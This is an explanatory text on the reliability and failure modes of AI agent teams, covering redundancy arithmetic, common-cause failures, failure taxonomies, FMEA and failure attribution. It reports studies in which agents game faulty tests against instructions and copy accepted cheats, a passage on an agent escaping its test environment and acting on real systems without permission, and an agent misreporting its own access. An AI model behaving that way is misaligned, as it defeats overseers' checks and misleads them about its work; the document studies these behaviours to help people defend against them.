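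The failures at Three Mile Island were small, but components did fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes accidents with no component failure at all, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software switched off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both worked as specified.

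As with the superseded maintenance procedure, a calculation from the components alone would miss this failure. An analyst who wanted to include such interactions would have many to consider, because eight components form 28 pairs and twenty form 190. For this reason, Dulac and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, separate from the reliability of its parts.

### What dependence does to the arithmetic

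If nobody knows whether failures are independent, the components' reliabilities give only a range for a series system:

max(0, r1 + r2 + ... + rn − (n − 1)) ≤ R ≤ min(r1, r2, ..., rn)

The upper limit holds because the system can't work more often than its worst component. The lower limit comes from adding up the failure rates. If twenty components each fail on 1% of requests, at most 20% of requests fail, and the total reaches 20% only if no two components fail on the same request. The system's reliability is therefore between 80% and 99%. The product law gives 81.8%, close to the bottom of the range. If failures tend to fall on the same requests, a series system is more reliable than the product law predicts.

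Redundancy reverses the effect. Suppose the shop can pay through either of two services, and each works 90% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 1% of the time, so the shop can pay 99% of the time. If they always fail together because both use the same bank, the shop can pay only 90% of the time, the same as with one service.

Voting is a form of redundancy for cases where nobody can tell directly which component is wrong. Three components answer, and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, and two wrong answers are enough to spoil the vote, the majority is right with probability

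p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three answers are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. At p = 90%, the vote is right 97.2% of the time. At p = 40%, it is right only 35.2% of the time, so when components are usually wrong, voting is slightly less accurate than using one alone.

An AI agent's repeated attempts at a task mostly all succeed or all fail, so taking a majority vote among them can add little reliability. Suppose an agent gets 99% of attempts right on easy requests and 40% right on hard ones, and a fifth of the requests are hard. A single attempt succeeds 87.2% of the time, while a majority vote of three succeeds 87.0% of the time and requires paying for three runs.

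A *common-cause failure* occurs when several components fail together for the same reason. The simplest way to model this, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that makes every component fail at once, and that the rest are independent. In the table below, each copy of a component fails on 1% of requests, and the last column assumes that a tenth of those failures have a shared cause.

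| Arrangement | Failures per million requests, all independent | Failures per million requests, one-tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two copies, either is enough | 100 | 1,081 |
| Three copies, any one is enough | 1 | 1,001 |
| Three copies, majority vote | 298 | 1,242 |

A third copy reduces the failures from 100 to 1 if the copies fail independently, but it hardly helps if they share a cause of failure. In that case, no number of further copies would bring the figure below 1,000, so an engineer who wants to go lower has to find the shared cause.

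Shared causes are often mundane. Dulac and colleagues mention a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off every engine's oil plugs. The *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes how hurry can lead a technician to mislabel an X-ray and a surgeon to miss the error, defeating several protections against operating on the wrong side of a patient.

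### Programs written separately that fail on the same inputs

In *N-version programming*, several programmers each write a version of the same program without consulting one another, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption.

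Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs, eight versions failed together.

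*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that if the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255. In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes, Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level but limited the conclusion to the one problem they had studied. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone still make the same mistakes. When they asked the students which parts had been difficult, the answers were strikingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

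A majority vote among three versions would still have been more reliable than a single version, but at least ten times less reliable than if the versions had failed independently. If exactly two versions had failed on each of the 1,255 inputs, a vote among three versions picked at random would have been wrong about 11 times in a million. If eight had failed each time, it would have been wrong about 250 times. With independent failures, the vote would have been wrong about once in a million, while an average single version must have failed on roughly 600 inputs or more.

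According to a summary in Shape of Code, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance test. If the programs had failed independently, a million inputs would have produced 6 joint failures among the Pascal programs, 57 among the Python programs and 6 among the Rust programs. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424.

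The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', so their joint failures were still rare. But using agents from different vendors did not make the programs fail independently. The nearly identical counts in three languages suggest that the problem or its specification caused the failures. All the agents worked from the same specification, and according to Shape of Code, no known published study separates the specification's effect from that of shared habits.

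Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together. A shop that has one copy of a model check refunds planned by another should therefore measure how often the checker misses the planner's actual mistakes, because the checker could be much better at catching mistakes in general.

### Errors in runs that succeed

A system can also survive a failure through *recovery*, noticing an error and correcting it before the task ends. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but corrects nine in ten of them before they do harm. Only 0.1% of its steps then cause lasting damage, so it can handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a task of 700 steps, almost all its successful runs would contain at least one corrected mistake.

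Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found something similar in debates between language models. In these debates, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, including questions in medicine, finance and ethics, and nearly half ended with a wrong answer. They also had a language model mark the errors in 500 debates that had ended correctly, without telling it the outcome. Of these 500 debates, 91.2% contained at least one error.

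| Kind of error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery or correction | 37% | 94% |
| Reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether the agents recover from their mistakes. The large gap in the recovery row is partly a matter of definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost necessarily left some error uncorrected. The equal rates for reasoning and evidence are more informative, because they are hard to reconcile with a strict series system, in which a single serious reasoning error would have made the debate fail.

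Debate helped overall, raising the share of right answers from 39% for the initial majority to 56% for the final answer. About a third of wrong majorities recovered, while about 9% of right ones were talked out of their answer. Agents that began in a correct minority changed the group's answer in 6% of debates and failed to do so in 14%. A wrong majority turned into a right answer in 56% of the medical debates but only 3% of the ethics debates.

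Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but the larger teams more often overrode a correct minority. By contrast, giving the agents access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Teams whose agents all used the same model communicated more smoothly than mixed teams but failed to recover from errors more often, perhaps because their members shared blind spots.

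These debates used open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Most were small, and all were far behind the strongest models of late 2026. The agents only discussed questions and did not change files or move money. The exact rates probably don't carry over to current agents, and a wrong payment is harder to reverse than a wrong answer in the first round of a debate.

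### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

A failure can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

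When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If three agents worked separately and each cheated 7% of the time, at least two of them would cheat on about 1.4% of problems. If the other two first saw the first agent's work and followed an accepted cheat 94% of the time, that figure would rise to about 7%, because the shared record would be a common cause of their cheating.

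Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied the method. In another, a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat was recorded as accepted than afterwards. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

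Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated.

The spread of cheating depends greatly on the model. Fourteen of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were designed so that honest work could never pass, which makes a teammate's cheat unusually useful. Cheating would presumably spread more slowly in ordinary work, where honest attempts can pass most tests.

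### Problems that every agent leaves to the others

A team can let a problem through even if no agent breaks a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers that all used the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

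With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs built by teams of agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all five models, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do, and neither does a team's good result on a different task.

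Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours shrank the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. The programmers had mostly stuck to their assigned modules, which was reasonable for each of them, but as with the Mars lander, the whole could fail even though its parts did what they were told.

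This explanation has some weaknesses. The language model that labelled the behaviours was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it was instructed not to let that happen. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models were Anthropic's. Lower safety scores also came with lower costs, so they partly reflect a different trade-off between two goals that the teams couldn't both meet.

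The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Having agents review one another's modules did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Review added checks on the modules but left nobody in charge of how they worked together. A group chat helped only some models.

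### When retries, votes, checks and rollback help

A retry helps if the cause of the failure is temporary. If 1% of calls to the payment service time out at random, one retry reduces the failures to 1 in 10,000. But if the refund agent is reading last year's rules, it will reach the same wrong answer every time. Retrying can also pay a customer twice if the service made the first payment but its confirmation got lost. The shop can prevent this by numbering each refund and having the service refuse to process the same number again.

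Voting helps when each voter is usually right and their mistakes fall on different cases, but the program that counts the votes must also work. Three independent components that are each right 99% of the time give a majority that is right 99.97% of the time. If the vote counter works only 99% of the time, the whole system is right 98.97% of the time, slightly less often than a single component. Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can lower reliability because it adds parts.

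An independent check is most useful when it draws on information the first agent didn't have. Pan and colleagues describe a theoretical result that a chain of agents that receives no new outside information can do worse than a single decision-maker with the same information. This fits the large effect of retrieval in Pitre and colleagues' debates. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

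Checks also stop good work. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong refunds and holds up 2% of correct ones. If the agent gets 500 of 10,000 refunds wrong, the checker stops 450 of them and holds up 190 correct ones. If the agent improves until only 50 are wrong, the checker stops 45 and holds up 199 correct ones. Employees would then spend most of their time releasing correct refunds and might start approving everything the checker sends them, in which case the two defences would no longer be independent.

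Rollback, or returning the system to an earlier state, requires somebody to notice the error in time and an action that can be undone. The shop can cancel a store credit, but the customer will still have read the email promising her $500. With AI agents, rollback may also have to cover what the agent has read. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Restoring the files but leaving the bad example in the conversation would undo only part of the damage.

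Any of these defences can itself cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Cook warns that remedies added after an accident usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove the hazard or simplify the design. The shop could, for example, set its payment software to reject any refund larger than the price of the order, whether the refund came from an outdated policy, an order number in the wrong field or a cheat copied from another agent.

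## Finding and classifying failure modes from records of failed runs

The shop has to know how its agent fails before it can choose among these defences. It can look for failures in *traces*, the full records of what an agent read, wrote and did during a run, or try to think of them in advance. Either way, someone has to decide when two failures are the same kind, and every later count of failures depends on that decision.

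### From traces to a list

The best-known list of failure modes drawn from traces is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, by Cemri and colleagues. They started with 150 traces from five *frameworks* (ready-made software for running teams of agents). ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent imitate software companies or engineering teams. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that operate everyday services such as email. AG2 is a general toolkit, which the researchers used for maths problems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on them, or roughly 48 minutes per trace if they divided the work.

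The experts used *grounded theory*, a method from the social sciences in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of starting with a list. They began with *open coding*, in which a reader describes what went wrong in their own words. The readers compare each new description with earlier ones, merge those that describe the same behaviour, and continue until further traces reveal no new kinds of failure. For the refund agent, they would probably merge "told the customer the limit was 30 days" and "applied last year's holiday rule" into "used outdated rules".

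Other people may not be able to apply a list made this way, so three experts tested and revised it over three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled the same five traces, discussed their disagreements, and then reworded, merged, added or deleted modes. The discussions took about ten hours in total. In the final rounds, the experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.88.

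### What kappa measures

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of cases on which they agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two employees read 100 failed refund requests and note whether outdated rules played a part. Both say yes to 10 requests and no to 80. They disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five. They agree on 90% of requests, but each says yes 15% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. At the same rate of yes answers, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to 97% agreement.

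The figure of 0.88 comes from very few traces and from three people who had spent hours resolving their disagreements, so it doesn't show that a newcomer would read the definitions the same way. A harder test covered two frameworks that weren't used to make the list, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The experts reached a kappa of 0.79 on these without changing any definitions.

Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model label traces automatically. When they gave it the definitions and some worked examples, its labels matched the experts' on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, the figures were 89% and 0.58. With the examples, the model found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about 17% of the failures it marked were ones the experts had not. Labeling cost an average of about $1.80 per trace, which made it affordable to label 1,642 traces from all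 seven frameworks.

### Fourteen modes in three categories

Cemri and colleagues presented the final version of their study at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Earlier drafts have different percentages, so the table uses the final ones.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of all marked failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
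| | Repeats steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
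| Verification | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks nothing, or only part | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures marked, not of runs. A run can contain several failures, and some runs succeeded despite them. Some MAST failures are therefore *errors* in the sense used earlier, which don't necessarily make the whole system fail.

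No single failure mode dominates across the seven frameworks. Eliminating the most common one, step repetition, would still leave 84% of the marked failures. One divided by the sum of the modes' squared shares, a common measure of concentration, is 9.8, about what ten equally common modes would give.

Failures can be much more concentrated within a single framework. AppWorld's agents often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. When ChatDev ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, it repeated steps in 96 of 100 runs and didn't recognise when to stop in 94. Those two modes made up 65% of all the failures marked in these runs. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) also describes the failures within one fixed system as often limited and recurring. The failures of any one team's agent should therefore be less varied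 than those in a catalogue drawn from many systems.

### Repairs to ChatDev

ChatDev's agents play the staff of a software company. In some traces, the agent playing the chief product officer closed a discussion before all of the chief executive's requirements had come up. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could close a discussion and the reviewers looked for unusual cases. On 32 programming tasks, such as a chess game for two players, success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. They also tried sending the work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review. That raised success from 25.0% to 40.6%, their largest gain.

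These percentages are 8, 11 and 13 of 32 tasks, so the best repair solved five more tasks than the original ChatDev. Even if the repaired system still solved every task the original had solved, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. ChatDev already solved 89.6% of HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, and the best repair raised this to 91.5%.

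The maths experiments with AG2 used more data, with 200 problems and six repetitions. Clearer instructions that included a checking step raised GPT-4's score from 84.75% to 89.75%, but splitting the work among three specialised agents made no significant difference. With the newer GPT-4o, each change raised the score by nearly five points. A fix that does little for one model can help another, so teams that change models should retest their old fixes.

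### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all 14 failure modes, because many come from how a team is organised. Part of their data allows a test of this. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on Qwen2.5-Coder and on CodeLlama, a smaller and much weaker model, with 100 runs for each combination.

| Marked in 100 runs | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
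|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 modes together | 801 | 293 | 580 | 213 |
| Repeats steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |

The stronger model reduced the total by 63% in both frameworks, but in ChatDev it made almost no difference to repetition and failures to stop. In MetaGPT, the same model nearly always stopped when it should, so the problem must have come largely from ChatDev's design or from how the automatic annotator labelled its conversations.

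Both of these models are now old, as are the strongest models in the study, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). The public models that METR tested in November 2026 completed half of tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. One of them could probably write the chess game that ChatDev's whole team struggled with, so MAST's failure frequencies are a poor guide to current systems.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to later models and reports large differences between them. In failed runs, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had high rates of nearly every failure mode, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash had lower rates.

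In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or companies and held private documents, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. The researchers derived 20 failure modes in four categories from the traces. No agent in any trace returned to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim, though some agents redid calculations.

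So at least one kind of verification failure has outlasted the models that MAST covers. This supports the conjecture by Cemri and colleagues, who claimed only that better models won't remove every failure mode. The 63% reduction is evidence against the stronger claim that better models hardly help. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked specifically for failures that arise because the agents are separate, and did not measure whether the older modes had become rarer. The direct test would be to run ChatDev and MetaGPT on their original tasks with current models.

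### Listing failures before they happen

Engineers have long used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which doesn't require traces. They go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, what its effects would be, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent or limit it. They can do this before the system has run, so they can list failures that are too rare or too damaging to wait for.

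Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI by sorting failures into four levels. Level 1 covers technical components, such as a retrieval program that returns the wrong document. Level 2 covers the loop in which an agent reads, plans and acts. The agent may skip a check or retry without limit, even though each output looks plausible on its own. Level 3 covers actions that exceed the agent's authority or violate privacy, honesty or safety. Level 4 covers networks of agents and the organisation around them, such as when several agents depend on one source or nobody is in charge of oversight.

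Three rows for the refund agent might look like this:

| Failure mode | Level | Cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies outdated refund rules | 1 | The shop changed its rules but not the document | Wrong answers to test requests with known answers | Rerun the test requests after every rule change |
| Pays the same refund twice | 2 | The payment succeeds, its confirmation gets lost, and the agent retries | Two payments for one order, or a jump in timeouts | Number each refund and cap the retries |
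| Refunds a stranger's order | 3 | The agent has permission to pay on any order and picks the wrong one | An attempted payment outside the customer's account | Have the payment software allow only the verified customer's orders |

The third control works outside the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend it for any action with external effects, because an agent may disregard a written instruction but cannot take an action it lacks permission to perform.

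They also measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose that in every 10,000 requests, the refund agent wrongly refuses 20 customers because of outdated rules, pays five $60 refunds twice, and sends one $2,000 refund for a stranger's order. If each wrongful refusal costs $40, the expected losses are $800, $300 and $2,000. The rarest failure causes the largest expected loss, which a ranking by frequency, like MAST's, would not show.

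FMEA includes only the failures that engineers think of, which is the opposite weakness to that of a list made from traces. Its levels also overlap. Pan and colleagues describe tests of hacking ability in which an agent found a way out of its closed environment (level 1), kept acting past the intended limits (level 2), affected real systems without permission (level 3) and exposed weak oversight of the test (level 4). A tally of incidents by level would count this one four times. It makes sense for the shop to write the FMEA table first, then read traces and add a row for each failure the table lacks.

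### Why the counts differ

Pitre and colleagues mixed the two approaches in their study of debates between language models, fixing six broad categories in advance and deriving the finer labels from 3,211 failed debates. A language model summarised each debate and proposed three to eight short tags. The researchers sorted the tags into the six categories, grouped those that didn't fit, and turned coherent groups into new labels. Their procedure then called for splitting any label with more than 600 distinct entries.

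The result was 26 labels, three of which were large enough to split into 11 narrower ones, making 34 at the finest level. The same debates therefore contain 6, 26 or 34 kinds of failure, depending on the level of detail, and a splitting threshold below 600 would have produced more. Of the 26 labels, sycophancy (undue deference to another agent or a user) applies to a single debate, while persistent wrong framing (agents keeping a mistaken interpretation after someone has offered a correction) applies to 1,993.

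*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) uses a far coarser classification, combining the findings of 27 papers on 19 benchmarks into six clusters. It groups published error categories by the stage at which an agent goes wrong, from reasoning to action. The clusters are tool-calling errors, planning failures, decline over long tasks, coordination failures, safety and security failures, and problems with the validity of measurements. The last cluster covers defects in the tests rather than failures of agents.

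*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) merged MAST's most common patterns into four categories for its study of 536 failed runs.

| Material | Broad groups | Finer modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,642 runs of seven frameworks (MAST) | 3 | 14 |
| 3,211 failed debates | 6 | 26, or 34 at the finest level |
| Over 2,500 runs by agents with private documents | 4 | 20 |
| 27 published papers | 6 | |
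| 536 failed runs on web tasks | | 4 |

The number of modes in this table depends mainly on how finely the researchers divided them, so we can't conclude that debates can fail in twice as many ways as software teams.

Finer categories also make agreement harder. Pitre and colleagues had three people label each of 200 failed debates. They measured agreement as the number of labels two people shared divided by the number either had used. It was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the finer labels. Before seeing the list, the same people had described the errors in their own words. Of those errors, 98.1% fitted a broad category and 93.4% a finer label, which is good evidence that the list covers what people notice in these debates.

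Percentages from different lists can mislead in the same way. Persistent wrong framing accounts for 17% of all labels assigned to the failed debates, almost the same as the 15.7% for the largest mode in MAST. But it appears in 62% of the debates, since each debate can have many labels. Comparing that 62% with MAST's 15.7% makes it seem that the debates have a dominant failure and the software teams don't.

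### What one repair removes

The number of failures that one repair removes doesn't depend on how anyone labels them. *MASLab* (2025) describes an example in AgentVerse, another framework for agent teams, which begins by asking a model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. When AgentVerse ran on a small Qwen model, replies in the wrong format caused 57% of its failures on a set of maths problems and 53% on a set of general questions, but only about 22% on a set of difficult science questions.

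An analyst could divide these format errors into missing brackets, extra text and the wrong number of agents, which would turn one dominant mode into three moderate ones. But a program that forced the model's reply into the right format would prevent all of these errors, so AgentVerse has a dominant problem on two of the three sets under either classification. On the third set, the same fix would leave most failures in place because the system usually gave a wrong answer in the right format.

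A single label can also cover failures that need different repairs, as MAST's "disobeys the task's requirements" does. Cemri and colleagues trace failures with this label to the design of the team, unclear user requests and the limits of the model. When they asked ChatDev for a daily word game, it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. They then explicitly ruled out a fixed list, but ChatDev used one again and added new errors. A clearer request would therefore repair only some of the failures with this label.

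A practical rule for the shop is to put two failures in the same mode if the same change would prevent both. Outdated holiday rules and outdated electronics rules would then be one mode if both come from the same neglected document, and two modes if different departments maintain them.

### Which failure decided the outcome

To predict what a fix will achieve, developers also have to identify which failure made a run fail, a task researchers call *failure attribution*. A natural test is whether the run would have succeeded without a given failure, but often several failures pass this test, or none does.

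When one failure leads to another, correcting any one of several may be enough to save the run. In a case that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, an agent could fetch web pages through a command line but said it had no access because its browser tool was off. When an agent makes a false report like this, the others tend to accept it and stop trying. If the final document then lists the pages as unavailable, the trace contains three failure modes: an agent that misjudged its own abilities, a claim that nobody checked, and a false statement in the result. Correcting either of the first two would have saved the run.

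When two unrelated failures are each enough to ruin a run, neither passes the test, because fixing one leaves the other. Suppose the shop reviews 100 failed refund requests and finds that 60 involved outdated rules, 60 involved a wrong amount, and every request had at least one of these problems. Then 20 requests had both, and updating the rules would rescue only the 40 that had no other problem. Such overlap is common in the debates. According to Pitre and colleagues, 78.6% of failed debates contained both a failure to recover and a failure in reaching consensus.

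After agents had agreed too early, they were 2.8 times as likely as in comparable debates to ignore a tool's result. After ignoring a tool's result, they were 1.4 times as likely to agree too early. Pitre and colleagues warn that these patterns do not establish causes.

Another approach is to compare successful runs with failed ones. Cemri and colleagues did this for ChatDev and MetaGPT and concluded that some modes are more "fatal" than others, because not recognising when to stop and withholding information appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. The evidence is thin, since their percentages imply 22 successful runs and 38 failed ones, with the stopping problem in four of the failed runs and withheld information in two. Even if the stopping problem were harmless, all four cases would fall among the failed runs by chance about 15% of the time. The successful runs averaged about one labelled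 failure each, and the failed runs about 1.3.

People who read the traces also disagree. Luan and colleagues had three annotators choose the primary category of each of their 536 failures. With only four categories, the annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.62 (a measure of agreement that allows for more than two people). All three picked the same step as the earliest point for a repair in 74% of runs. A fourth expert reviewed all the evidence, and the expert's set of categories differed from the annotators' combined labels in 21% of runs.

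Automatic judges are no more consistent. Pitre and colleagues had a language model check the same debates for premature consensus twice, using nearly identical definitions. The two sets of labels agreed on 81% of debates, again a kappa of 0.62. Ordinary language models that labeled whole debates without the study's step-by-step procedure did especially poorly on the finer labels.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as partly legitimate. Because agents depend on one another, a failed run may have more than one defensible explanation, so the paper's benchmark keeps the views of several experts instead of forcing them into one answer. This makes sense for cases like the unavailable web pages, where either of two corrections would have worked. But an experiment can often answer the narrower question of whether a particular repair would have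 saved a particular run.

### Replaying a failed run

Rerunning a failed task is a weak experiment. Luan and colleagues reran their failed tasks and got the same failure only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. At most 6.9% of the failed tasks succeeded within three attempts, so roughly a quarter of the reruns must have failed in some other way. An agent may therefore fail a task consistently, as in most of METR's repeated runs, but in different ways from run to run, so that the failure mode an annotator records depends partly on chance.

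Their alternative, SymTrace, records every reply from the model and its tools. To test a repair, it restarts the system and feeds back the recorded replies up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the original. It then applies the repair and lets the system run live. Replays reproduced the original failure only 81% of the time, because the run can still turn out differently after the chosen step.

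Luan and colleagues rescued 108 of 536 failed runs (20.15%) with one repair each, aimed at a suspicious step. The best method that reran whole tasks rescued 37, with up to three attempts per task. Some of the 108 may have succeeded by chance, since the rest of the run was live. The other 428 runs failed again. In some, the repair may have targeted the wrong step or given poor guidance. Others may have had a second failure later in the run, as in a series system where repairing one part only exposes the next broken one.

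Replay needs complete records, which many systems don't keep. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard monitoring covers measures such as the number of calls and their cost, but omits details developers need, such as how often an agent retried, what triggered the retry and why a step failed. Replay also requires the outside world to be in its original state, so the shop would have to use a copy of its payment system. With complete records and that copy, it could replay 100 failed refunds with the correct rules inserted and count how many succeed. The shop could use that count to estimate how much updating the document would help, even if its employees never agreed on what to call the failures.

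## Estimating the failure modes nobody has seen yet

Replaying traces can only explain failures that have already happened, so a list made from 100 failed refunds leaves out any failure modes that didn't occur among them, mostly rare ones. The shop can estimate how often these missing modes will appear from how often it has seen each known one, though it can't describe them.

Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects in a forest and try to estimate how many species they missed. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software. Each test corresponds to a trapped insect, and its species is the property the tester wants to track, such as which part of the program runs or what kind of failure results.

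### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose the shop has sorted 200 failed requests into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds occurred once and six occurred twice. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

f1 / n

where f1 is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once and n is the number of failures. For the shop this is 12/200, or 6%.

To see why, imagine the 200 failures in random order. Twelve of them are the only failure of their kind on the list. The last failure was new when it arrived only if it is one of those 12. Each failure is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new is 12 in 200. The chance that the 201st will be new is almost the same.

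The method goes back to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes in the Second World War. Böhme cites results showing that it is accurate for large samples, but 200 failures is a small sample. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

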